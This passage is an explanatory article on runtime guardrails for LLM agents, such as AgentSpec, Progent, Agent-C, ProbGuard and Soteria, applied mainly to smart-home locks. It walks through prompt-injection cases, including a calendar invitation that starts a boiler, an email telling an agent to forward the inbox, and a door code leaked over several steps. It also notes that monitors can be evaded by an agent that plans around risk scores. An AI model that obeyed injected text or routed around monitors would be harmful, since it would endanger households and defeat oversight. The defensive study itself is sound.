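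Device makers can let users lock and unlock doors through Amazon's Alexa assistant, and companies that use Alexa describe PIN checks much like Google's. When Alexa could first unlock doors, Consumer Reports reported that the feature was off by default. To turn it on, users had to re-enter their Amazon email and password and set a PIN, which they then had to speak at every unlock. Alarm.com's own Alexa service requires a four-digit PIN to unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm, according to the company's help page *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*.

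The lock maker Schlage (2023) recommends changing the PIN regularly and says customers can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a stored set of actions that can start on a schedule. Anyone who does this should check whether the routine still requires the PIN, since there may be nobody in the room to say it.

If a spoken PIN enters the context of an agent's language model, a later prompt injection might cause the agent to use it again. To prevent this, the software around the model would need to collect the PIN separately and pass it directly to the lock.

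### Checks at the hub before language models

A designer can also put the check at the hub, which is the device or service that passes commands to everything in the home. Researchers worked on this before language models arrived. The untrusted programs then were small apps that linked devices together, such as one that unlocked the door when the owner's phone came within range.

In 2017, Jia, Chen and colleagues built ContexIoT for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. SmartThings granted permissions broadly, so an app that needed only to lock a door could also unlock it. ContexIoT added code to each app that paused it before every sensitive action and collected the action's context: the event that had started the app, the path the app had taken through its code, and the data it was using. If the owner had already approved the action in that context, it went ahead. Otherwise, the system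 showed the owner the context, prompted them for a decision and saved the answer.

The researchers tested it on 25 apps containing attacks, and it distinguished the attack from normal use in all of them. With 283 commercial apps, it added a nearly negligible delay and asked for permission so rarely that the researchers did not expect owners to tire of the requests.

IoTGuard, which Celik, Tan and McDaniel published in 2019, added checks on apps in combination. One app might turn on the heating at dusk while another opens the windows whenever the house is warm. Each is harmless alone, but together they leave the windows open at night. IoTGuard also inserted code into the apps to report events and intended actions to a central server. The server kept a model of how the apps and devices affected one another and blocked actions that would lead to a state the safety policies prohibited. In a simulated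 home with 65 apps, IoTGuard blocked 16 such states, involving 11 of the apps. It added about 17% to the running time of a single app.

ContexIoT's method is hard to transfer to a language model, because a model can arrive at "unlock the door" from any wording in any message. An ordinary app has a limited number of paths through its code, so once an owner approves a path, the system can recognise it next time.

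IoTGuard's rules about the state of the home transfer more easily. A rule against opening the windows while the house is empty makes sense whether the command comes from an app, an agent or an attacker. But such rules would not have helped much with the boiler in the invitation case, because heating water on an ordinary day is safe and the only problem was that nobody in the household had asked for it.

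### Home Assistant and the price of a narrow scope

Home Assistant is open-source software that many hobbyists use to run their smart homes. Its interface for language models lets a model send a fixed set of commands to the entities the household has exposed. (An entity is a device or one of its functions, such as a lamp or a temperature reading.) If the household has not exposed the lock, the model cannot use this interface to open it.

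In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) of Oregon State University wanted an agent that could repair a smart home as well as operate it, for example by recovering a failed automation or dealing with a device service that had gone offline. They judged the exposed-entities interface too limited because it excludes all administrative tasks, so they gave their agent tools that used Home Assistant's REST interface. This is a general programming interface that can manage devices, automations and connections to outside services.

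Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez replaced the narrow scope with other precautions. The agent needed a temporary access token for every tool, and an authorised user could revoke these tokens at any time. It had no tools for the parts of Home Assistant that manage the operating system and network settings. When the researchers told it to access those parts, it tried with the tools it had and failed. The test home combined dummy devices with real ones, such as a smart light, and included no critical devices.

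Leaving them out was sensible for an experiment, but it also shows the limits of the other precautions. The token controls whether the agent may use its tools at all, and revoking it stops everything, but neither step checks whether a particular action is a good idea. That hardly matters when the agent controls only a lamp. A family that wants an agent to answer the door has to connect the lock, and would then need a check on individual actions.

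The agent could also write working automations, which run later without it. A mediator that checks only the agent's direct commands might approve saving a new rule, which looks harmless, and never check the unlock that the rule triggers at 3 a.m. The mediator would have to check every action in a new automation before approving the automation.

The study also gives some idea of how much the wider access helped. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to generate 50 problems involving failures such as power cuts, cloud outages and sensors that disagree, and checked each one by hand. They tested six models on 25 of the problems, prompting or running each model in four different ways. They scored each model's commands against the correct ones, penalising both wrong and missing commands. No combination of model and method averaged above 49%. The best reached about 90% on existing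 test instructions to control several devices at once.

On those figures, a household that kept the narrow interface would have given up repairs that the agents did poorly. Ordinary control of lights and heating does not need administrative access. Because there were only 25 problems, the repair scores are uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers also chose their commercial models partly for low cost, and stronger ones are now available. As agents get better at repairs, households that refuse them administrative access will give up more.

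That drawback is partly avoidable, because an agent can find a fault mostly by reading and doesn't need to change anything until the repair. An agent with permission to read error logs and device states could work out why the heating automation failed and propose a correction. The owner or a mediator could then decide whether to apply it.

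## AgentSpec: written rules checked before each action

A household that connects its front-door lock to an agent needs to check each unlock as well as limit which devices the agent can reach. AgentSpec is a small programming language for writing such checks. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) developed it at Singapore Management University and published the work in the proceedings of ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. Someone writes the rules in advance, and ordinary program code checks each proposed action against them before the agent's software executes it.

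### From trigger to enforcement

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to take a certain kind of action, a change in its surroundings, or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. The enforcement is what the software does if every predicate returns true.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to a bank account. The user asks it to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son and often receives money. Bob's transfers should go through without fuss, but the user might later hire somebody else called Bob. This is their rule:

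```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the model proposes a transfer, AgentSpec pauses the agent and runs the function `is_to_family_member`. If the function returns true, the transfer goes ahead. If it returns false, the user sees the transfer and decides whether to allow it. The function has to check the account and not just the name, or it will treat the new employee as the son.

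The author of a rule can choose from four enforcements:

- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user, and ends the task if the user refuses.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the agent's model that the action broke a rule and has it plan another.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the author chose in advance, such as making a car keep a longer distance.

Self-examination offers the least protection against prompt injection, because the model that chose the bad action also chooses its replacement, and the hostile text may still be in its context.

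A rule applies only when all its conditions are true, so adding a condition makes it narrower. Someone who adds "the amount is over $50" to the bank rule to make it stricter could let the agent send $40 to a stranger without asking. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so AgentSpec stops only the dangers that the rule writers thought of.

### A rule for the front door

Here is an illustrative rule in the same form, which does not come from the paper:

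```
rule @confirm_unverified_guest
trigger
    UnlockFrontDoor
check
    !is_verified_guest
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

With this rule, the agent can let Sam in without asking the owner if `is_verified_guest` returns true. Otherwise, the owner has to approve. A stricter household could replace `user_inspection` with `stop`. Another could use `invoke_action` to ring a bell indoors so somebody goes to the door.

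The wording of the condition also matters when something breaks. Suppose the function depends on a doorbell camera that is offline, and it returns false because it cannot confirm anything. The rule above then prompts the owner. If the condition were `is_stranger` instead of `!is_verified_guest`, the same false result would leave the rule inactive, and the door would open.

### Tests on code, household robots and cars

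Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent and tested them on existing collections of dangerous situations.

| Agent | Test cases | Rules | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes and runs code | 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, from RedCode-Exec | 25 | Over 90% of unsafe executions prevented |
| Operates a simulated household robot | 250 hazardous tasks of 10 kinds, from SafeAgentBench, plus safe tasks | 12 | No hazardous task completed |
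| Drives a car with Baidu's Apollo software | 8 situations in which the car had broken traffic rules, from FixDrive | 6 | Full compliance |

The code agent tried to run a program for 422 of the 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The figure of over 90% probably leaves out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the fault that the instruction had requested. Without them, the share is 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary. The test used only risky instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

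The household test is closer to a consumer device. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents tested on SafeAgentBench refused only 5–10% of its hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent in the AgentSpec study completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, 69% of those that damaged property and 15% of those that risked an electric shock. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, though even without rules it had completed none of the tasks involving damage from spilled liquid.

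The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks that the agent completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. Even without rules, the agent failed about four safe tasks in ten, and it probably failed some of the hazardous tasks through lack of ability too. With a more capable agent, the rules would have more hazardous actions to stop.

Wang and colleagues do not name the models that ran the code and household agents. (The same group's later system, *ProbGuard* (2025), used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for its household agent.)

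Checking the rules took very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating its conditions took 1.11 milliseconds for the household agent and 2.83 for the code agent. On average, the household agent ran for 9.82 seconds and the code agent for 25.4 seconds. These figures do not include waiting for a person to answer or for a model to re-examine its plan.

### Rules written by a language model

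Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the household agent, they summarised the dangers in ten plain-English guidelines, such as keeping objects that cannot be heated off stove burners. They gave o1 a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules with their code, and 25 of the 250 hazardous cases as examples. They kept the rest for testing.

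The resulting rules had a precision of 95.56% (the share of flagged cases that were hazardous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of hazardous cases that were flagged). They would therefore miss about 29 of every 100 hazards. With the handwritten rules, the agent had completed none of the hazardous tasks.

The paper also reports that o1's rules stopped 95.56% of risky household cases. Recall measures that same share, so this conflicts with the lower recall figure. The lower figure fits better with the researchers' account of hazards that the rules missed.

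Precision also depends on how common hazards are. If half the test tasks were hazardous, then in a home with 200 safe tasks for each hazardous one, only about one in ten of the flags raised by the same rules would be correct.

Some of o1's mistakes came from missing a detail. A rule about lit candles did not check whether the agent was picking one up, and the stove rule did not cover putting a kettle full of wine on the burner. Others came from vague guidelines. One guideline prohibited pouring liquids with unsafe results, and o1 banned all pouring, which would stop the agent from watering the plants.

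In the code test, o1's rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs, but sometimes protected only the sensitive files that its examples had mentioned. In the driving test, the rules prevented five of the eight violations. One rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the car's following distance.

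Current models are much stronger than o1 and would probably write better rules from the same guidelines. But no model can work out from general knowledge whom a particular family wants to let in.

### Computing "is the guest verified?"

Predicates are easy to compute in the simulated home because the agent's planned steps name the objects. If the plan is to find the laptop and then pour, a function can check whether "laptop" is on a list of things that can safely get wet, such as houseplants, and return false because it isn't. One such rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. In a real kitchen, the robot would first have to recognise the laptop, which might be partly hidden.

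*HomeGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based systems struggle in real homes for this reason. Descriptions of a cluttered room are unreliable, and objects can interact in so many ways that writing predicates for all of them by hand is impractical. The paper proposes using a model that can interpret images instead. Such a model could recognise the laptop, but people could no longer read the check line by line to see what it will do.

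For the front door, `is_verified_guest` could use several sources, none of which settles the question alone.

| Source | What the function tests | How it can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The message | The sender claims to be Sam | Anyone can make that claim |
| The calendar | Sam is due to visit now | A stranger's invitation may have created the entry |
| The doorbell camera | The face matches a photo of Sam | Poor light, a lookalike, or somebody standing behind Sam |
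| Sam's phone | The phone is close to the door | Somebody else may be carrying it |
| A keypad | The visitor typed Sam's code | Sam may have shared the code |

If the function relies on the calendar, a stranger could add a visit using the same method as the invitation attack on Gemini, and then arrive for it. The function would be safer if it counted only events that the owner had entered, provided the calendar records who made each one. In AgentSpec, a function that o1 writes receives the user's request and a record of the agent's steps so far. Part of that record may be text from outsiders, so whoever writes the function has to track which parts an attacker could have written.

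Requiring two sources to agree, such as the calendar and the camera, makes it harder for a stranger to get in, but Sam has to wait outside whenever either one fails. The millisecond timings above would not apply, because matching a face takes longer than looking up a word in a list.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. A manufacturer could supply general ones about stoves and laptops, since 12 rules were enough for all 250 household hazards, but rules about guests depend on the home. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that such rules transfer poorly between settings. It tested AgentSpec rules for agents in four simulated settings, including office work, banking and travel. In the setting they were written for, the rules caught nearly every attack that led to a forbidden action. They caught almost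 none in the others, because the tools and the lists of approved recipients were different.

A family that copied its neighbours' rules would have the same trouble, because those rules refer to the neighbours' lock and friends. TOAIAF, a scoring procedure for home and wearable agents, was motivated by a similar criticism, that tools like AgentSpec serve developers.

### Progent: new permissions for each task

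*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), developed at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities, reduces the work of writing rules by having a language model write a new set for each task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Unlike AgentSpec, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else.

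In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack permission to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule in the policy allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

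The injection could also fool the model that writes the policy, so Progent passes each proposed update to a solver, a program that works out by logic whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. Updates that would allow such a call need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, only 6% of updates needed approval.

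Progent sets permissions for each request, which is useful against attacks like the calendar invitation that started a boiler. A fixed list of permitted devices could not stop such attacks. When a user asks for the day's events, Progent should produce a policy that allows only reading the calendar. Starting the boiler would then require wider permissions, which a careful user would refuse.

Shi and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of injection tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies. In these tests, the system automatically approved every widening of a policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each later widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.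 Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

These percentages are not comparable with AgentSpec's, because Progent is designed for well-meaning users and for danger that comes from text the agent reads. In AgentSpec's household test, the danger came from the user's own instructions. If a user asked the agent to pour water on a laptop, Progent's model might well write a policy that allowed it.

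Progent's conditions can refer only to a tool's arguments, so a condition on the command "unlock, front door" cannot depend on who is at the door. This restriction allows a solver to compare two policies. AgentSpec can call any function, including one that checks a camera, but no solver could reliably compare rules that depend on arbitrary code.

The household's standing instruction to let in expected guests is also hard for Progent, since the policy must allow unlocking from the start. Unlocking the door in response to a forged text from "Sam" would then need no extra permission. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They also exclude agents that work through a graphical interface, so Progent as tested cannot check a tap on a phone screen.

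*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) examined an earlier version of Progent and found that its guarantees depended on correct and complete policies. It also warned that hostile text could cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver now detects any such change, but it cannot determine whether the task requires it. The user decides that, either directly or through a setting.

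### Results from other groups

The main results for AgentSpec and Progent come from their own developers. Several other groups have since compared their own systems with AgentSpec and reported weaker results for it than its developers did. All of these groups had a reason to want their own system to look better.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoSpec* that even good rules become outdated as developers change an agent's model, tools and prompts. Their system starts from expert-written rules in AgentSpec's form and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe, for example by approving or rejecting an action. It collects the runs that the current rules misclassify, looks for predicates that separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones, and tries edits such as "block deletion unless the file is temporary". It then keeps the best edit and repeats. In tests on 291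 recorded runs, the revisions removed up to 94% of the false alarms. After four or five rounds, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for household tasks. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

AutoSpec chooses from a library of 16 to 24 existing predicates in each domain, so it could not create `is_verified_guest`. It also needs examples of harm, and a home with one harmful action a month would take years to supply enough. The manufacturer would therefore have to pool records from many homes, including records of who visits whom.

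Stopping actions reduced the number of completed tasks in AgentSpec's household test, but it doesn't always do so. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case in which it increased the number, because the blocked actions would have silently damaged data and made the task impossible to finish. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own checks and found no significant effect. The effect evidently depends on what the agent would have done next.

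*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used only three AgentSpec rules, against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. It studied failures including agents that drifted from their role or rewrote their own goals. These rules are not designed to catch such failures, so the comparison is weak evidence of what AgentSpec could do with better rules.

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare AgentSpec and Progent with their own system, which checks the whole run so far. Their system caught violations spread over several steps that the other two missed. On 152 labelled runs, its F1 score was 15.8 percentage points above that of the strongest baseline. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates runtime monitors, including AgentSpec, as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvement, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a few.

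AgentSpec's functions can in principle read the record of earlier steps, so rules could check sequences of actions. But according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), typical rules inspect only the pending call and at most one flag set earlier in the session. If a home agent looks up the door code to answer the owner's question and texts four digits to a stranger ten minutes later, a rule that examines only the text message will find nothing wrong with it.

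## Rules about sequences of actions

Both steps in the door-code leak are permitted, because the household wants its agent to look up the code when the owner asks and to text guests and delivery drivers. The harm comes from doing one after the other. Kaptein and colleagues give a similar example from a company, in which an agent reads a database, which is harmless, and then emails somebody outside the company, which may give away what it read.

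Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could then no longer answer the owner or reply to a guest. A filter that searches outgoing messages for four-digit numbers would catch the code when it is written in digits, but it would also hold up "see you at 1830" and miss a code spelled out in words. To do better, the mediator needs the execution path, which is the record of what the agent has already done.

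### A policy that includes the path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

- `A` is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- `P_i` is the path so far: the agent's first `i` steps, with the type, input and output of each.
- `s*` is the proposed action. It has a type and an input but no output, because the agent has not carried it out yet.
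- `Σ` is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that the action would violate policy `j`. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same result.

A simple rule for the door code would return 1 if the proposed action sends a message outside the household and the path contains a step that read the code, and 0 otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graduated version. Someone assigns each data source a sensitivity, and the score for an outgoing message is the highest sensitivity among the sources the agent has read, divided by the scale's maximum. If the calendar rates 3 out of 10 and the door code 8, a text to Sam scores 0.3 after the agent has read only the calendar and 0.8 after it has read the code. The mediator might allow the first text and ask the owner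 about the second. It can store the highest sensitivity so far and update it after each step, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path.

Access control, which uses a list of what each program may do, is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. It ignores the path, so it returns the same value before and after the agent reads the code. It usually also ignores the message's contents and the organisation's state.

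The fourth input matters when agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the code and leaves a note for a second agent, which sends the text. Neither agent's path contains both steps, so only a shared record can reveal the leak. A company can maintain such a record for all its agents, but probably nobody maintains one in a home where different firms make the phone's agent and the speaker's.

Several policies may apply to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

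```
v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)
```

The combined score treats violations of different policies as independent. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40, so a mediator could block an action that every policy scored low. The framework also assumes that the agent does not plan around the scores. An agent with a long memory and access to the scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

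The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not measure how many leaks such policies would catch or how many harmless messages they would delay.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break one. Such a monitor has only the record of the steps so far, so it has no information about later steps and cannot compare this run with others that might have happened. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation shows in a finite record of steps and nothing later in the run can repair it.

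One of Schneider's example policies bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces it has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It allows every action in the first state. Reading a file moves it to the second, where it blocks all sending. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, and the same design would work for the door code.

The rule "Never unlock the door before checking the visitor's identity" is a safety property because once the agent unlocks the door without a check, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The monitor can therefore block the unlock if the record contains no earlier check.

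No finite record of an agent's actions can prove that it has broken the rule "eventually lock the door." If the door is unlocked at 3:05, the agent may still lock it at 3:06, and if it is unlocked at midnight, the agent may still lock it after that. Stopping the agent before it locks the door would ensure that it never does.

Schneider's result also explains why rules about leaks tend to be broader than necessary. The household wants no message to depend on the door code, but checking this requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the code had been different, which a record of one run doesn't show. A monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages at all after the agent reads the code, which also stops the agent from texting "running late". Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, but that the strictest rule forbids everything.

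### What a timer or an inserted action changes

Adding a deadline turns the locking rule into a safety property. If the rule is "Lock the door within five minutes of opening it", any record in which the door stays unlocked for longer is a clear violation. But in 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues showed in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that a monitor that can only stop actions still can't enforce a rule like this, because the rule is broken when the five minutes run out, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

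They solve the puzzle by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three minutes after a failure, because it observes the failure and the clock and can block the login. A smart home could likewise refuse remote unlocking for three minutes after a wrong code. A monitor can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three minutes of a request, because it has nothing to block.

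A timer is therefore useful only if the mediator can act before time runs out. Walker, Bauer and Ligatti (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Such a mediator could send the lock command after four and a half minutes without the agent's cooperation. The timed unlock in matter.js does much the same inside the lock, so it should work even if the agent's phone has run out of battery.

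An action the mediator inserts can fail, for example if a bolt jams or slides out while the door is ajar. It can also cause harm, such as locking out someone who has taken out the rubbish. The mediator therefore needs to check the actions it inserts as well as the ones it receives.

### Agent-C: checking the order while the model generates the call

Agent-C, from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One shop rule requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. In one run with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's output, the agent opened an order and disclosed its details to someone it had not identified.

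Here is an illustrative rule for the front door, modelled on their language:

```
before(
    unlock(door="front"), True,
    f: verify_visitor(door="front"),
    output(f) == "verified"
)
```

The unlock rule requires an earlier call to `verify_visitor` that returned "verified". But if the agent verified Sam at three o'clock, the rule would still allow an unlock for somebody else at nine, provided the record covers both. Whoever writes the rule would need to tie each check to one visit, for example by requiring both calls to share a visit number. The shop rule has a condition of this kind, which requires the identified customer to own the order the agent is about to open.

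Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and records every call and result. While a language model is generating a tool call, Agent-C looks up any facts it needs and uses a solver to check whether adding the unfinished call to the record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back, makes the tokens (small pieces of text) that caused the violation less likely, and has the model generate that part again. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with those models Agent-C checks the call after it is complete and requests another if the call would break a rule.

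Looking up facts matters because the record may not contain them. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its instructions included the rule. Agent-C compared the request with the shop's payment records, and Claude then refused and passed the case to a person.

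Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of tasks completed from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, rule-following rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Open models followed the rules in an average of 37.8% of runs without a guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.3% with AgentSpec (which checks each action against written rules) and 100% with Agent-C.

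Agent-C should score 100% by design, since it blocks every call that breaks one of its rules. The score does not measure whether the rules cover everything the shop cares about. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, but Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. Some of the gain may therefore come from runs that would have reached the right result without Agent-C but broken a rule on the way.

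### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

Agent-C acts when the next call would break a rule. For some hazards in the home, that is too late. *ProbGuard* gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove to make dinner and then gets a request to fetch a parcel. The rule is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither turning on the stove nor leaving the kitchen breaks this rule. As with the lock, the violation happens when too much time passes, so the monitor has to act before the ten minutes are up.

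ProbGuard reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether a robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps and turned the stove on at 31 of them, or 16.85%. ProbGuard uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. It then calculates the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

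A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, there is a 70% chance that it turns the stove off next, which ends the task safely, and a 30% chance that it leaves. Once it has left, there is an 80% chance that it returns in time and a 20% chance that it stays away too long. Let *k* be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and *a* the probability of staying safe once the robot is away:

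```
k = 0.7 + 0.3a
a = 0.8k
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *k* = 0.7 + 0.24*k*, so *k* = 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.92, and *a* is about 0.74. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot can cook, and the monitor intervenes as soon as it leaves the kitchen. At 0.95, the monitor intervenes whenever the stove is on, so the robot cannot cook. At 0.7, the monitor intervenes only after the robot has been away too long.

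When there is little data, a single observation can change the answer. Suppose the 80% came from ten recorded absences, in eight of which the robot returned in time. If it had returned in time in only seven, *k* would be 0.7 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.89, and the monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would flag any cooking. ProbGuard learned its household models from 30 runs per task. The researchers calculated that a formal guarantee that the estimates were within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence, would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

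Two responses were tested in simulated household tasks. One stops the task. The other adds a warning to the model's prompt and lets the agent continue. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
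| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

The last column is the remainder, assuming no run counted as both unsafe and completed. This seems likely because the figures without monitoring add up to 100%.

Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, mainly because it stopped the agent from doing almost anything. Warning the model led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 0.5. But the model can ignore a warning, and about one run in seven was still unsafe, which is too many for an agent that controls a front door. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey of agent safety, suggests combining early warnings with firm blocks on the most serious violations. For the stove, that could mean a warning when the robot leaves the kitchen and an automatic shut-off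 at nine minutes.

False alarms are another reason not to set the threshold high. In separate tests on driving software, ProbGuard flagged no safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. Speed is less of a problem, because ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance. Looking one up takes under 50 milliseconds, compared with about 430 to calculate it.

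The chain can also leave out relevant history. If a robot is more likely to forget the stove after leaving the kitchen twice, a model that uses only the current state will underestimate the risk unless its designer adds the number of absences to the state. The recorded runs are also a poor guide to an agent that has just read a prompt injection, because its behaviour may no longer resemble them.

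### Soteria: verifying the plan first

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The model writes its plan as a small program with branches, such as "if the customer booked within 24 hours, cancel; otherwise refuse". A program verifier then tries to prove that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every branch obeys the rules.

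In one example of Soteria's use, an airline agent has to cancel a reservation. It plans to look up the booking, check that the customer made it within the last 24 hours and cancel it. The airline's rules also require a check that the customer has not already taken any of the flights. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it and reports the omission to the model. The model can revise the plan up to eight times. If part of it remains unproved, Soteria goes ahead with the best version it has.

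The agent may depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call against the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan's remaining steps for another way to proceed.

A plan verifier can check some "eventually" duties. In one set of test tasks, the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by blocking calls, because the violation is a missing call. Soteria checks that every branch leading to success includes the reading step, and it looks for unfinished duties at the end of the task. Schneider's limit does not apply to this check, because the verifier analyses all the plan's branches instead of the record of one run. A household could require every branch that unlocks the door to lock it again. But the proof covers only the plan, so the lock still needs its own timer in case the agent crashes while the door is unlocked.

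He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, which involve long procedures with files and documents. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed in brackets by the share completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
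| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 64.0% (52.0%) | 62.0% (56.0%) | 88.0% (88.0%) |
| Shop | 53.5% (46.5%) | 44.7% (37.7%) | 90.4% (90.4%) |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% (11.6%) | 27.9% (9.3%) | 18.6% (18.6%) |

Agents guarded by Soteria broke no rules with any model. On Toolathlon, the guarded agent completed fewer tasks than the unguarded one, but the unguarded agent broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. Smaller models gained less in some tests. GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the airline tasks safely with Soteria and 50% with AgentSpec.

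The monitor accounts for much of this. Without it, the agent can depart from a verified plan, so the plan only guides the agent, much like an instruction in a prompt. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini followed the rules in only 80% of its airline runs. Adding the monitor raised that to 100%, and safe completion from 50% to 60%.

A language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. Each set had between 24 and 41 rules. The researchers also fixed wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the count of zero violations refers to rules they had improved after seeing the agents at work. The maker of a home agent could improve its rules this way using test homes, but a family could not.

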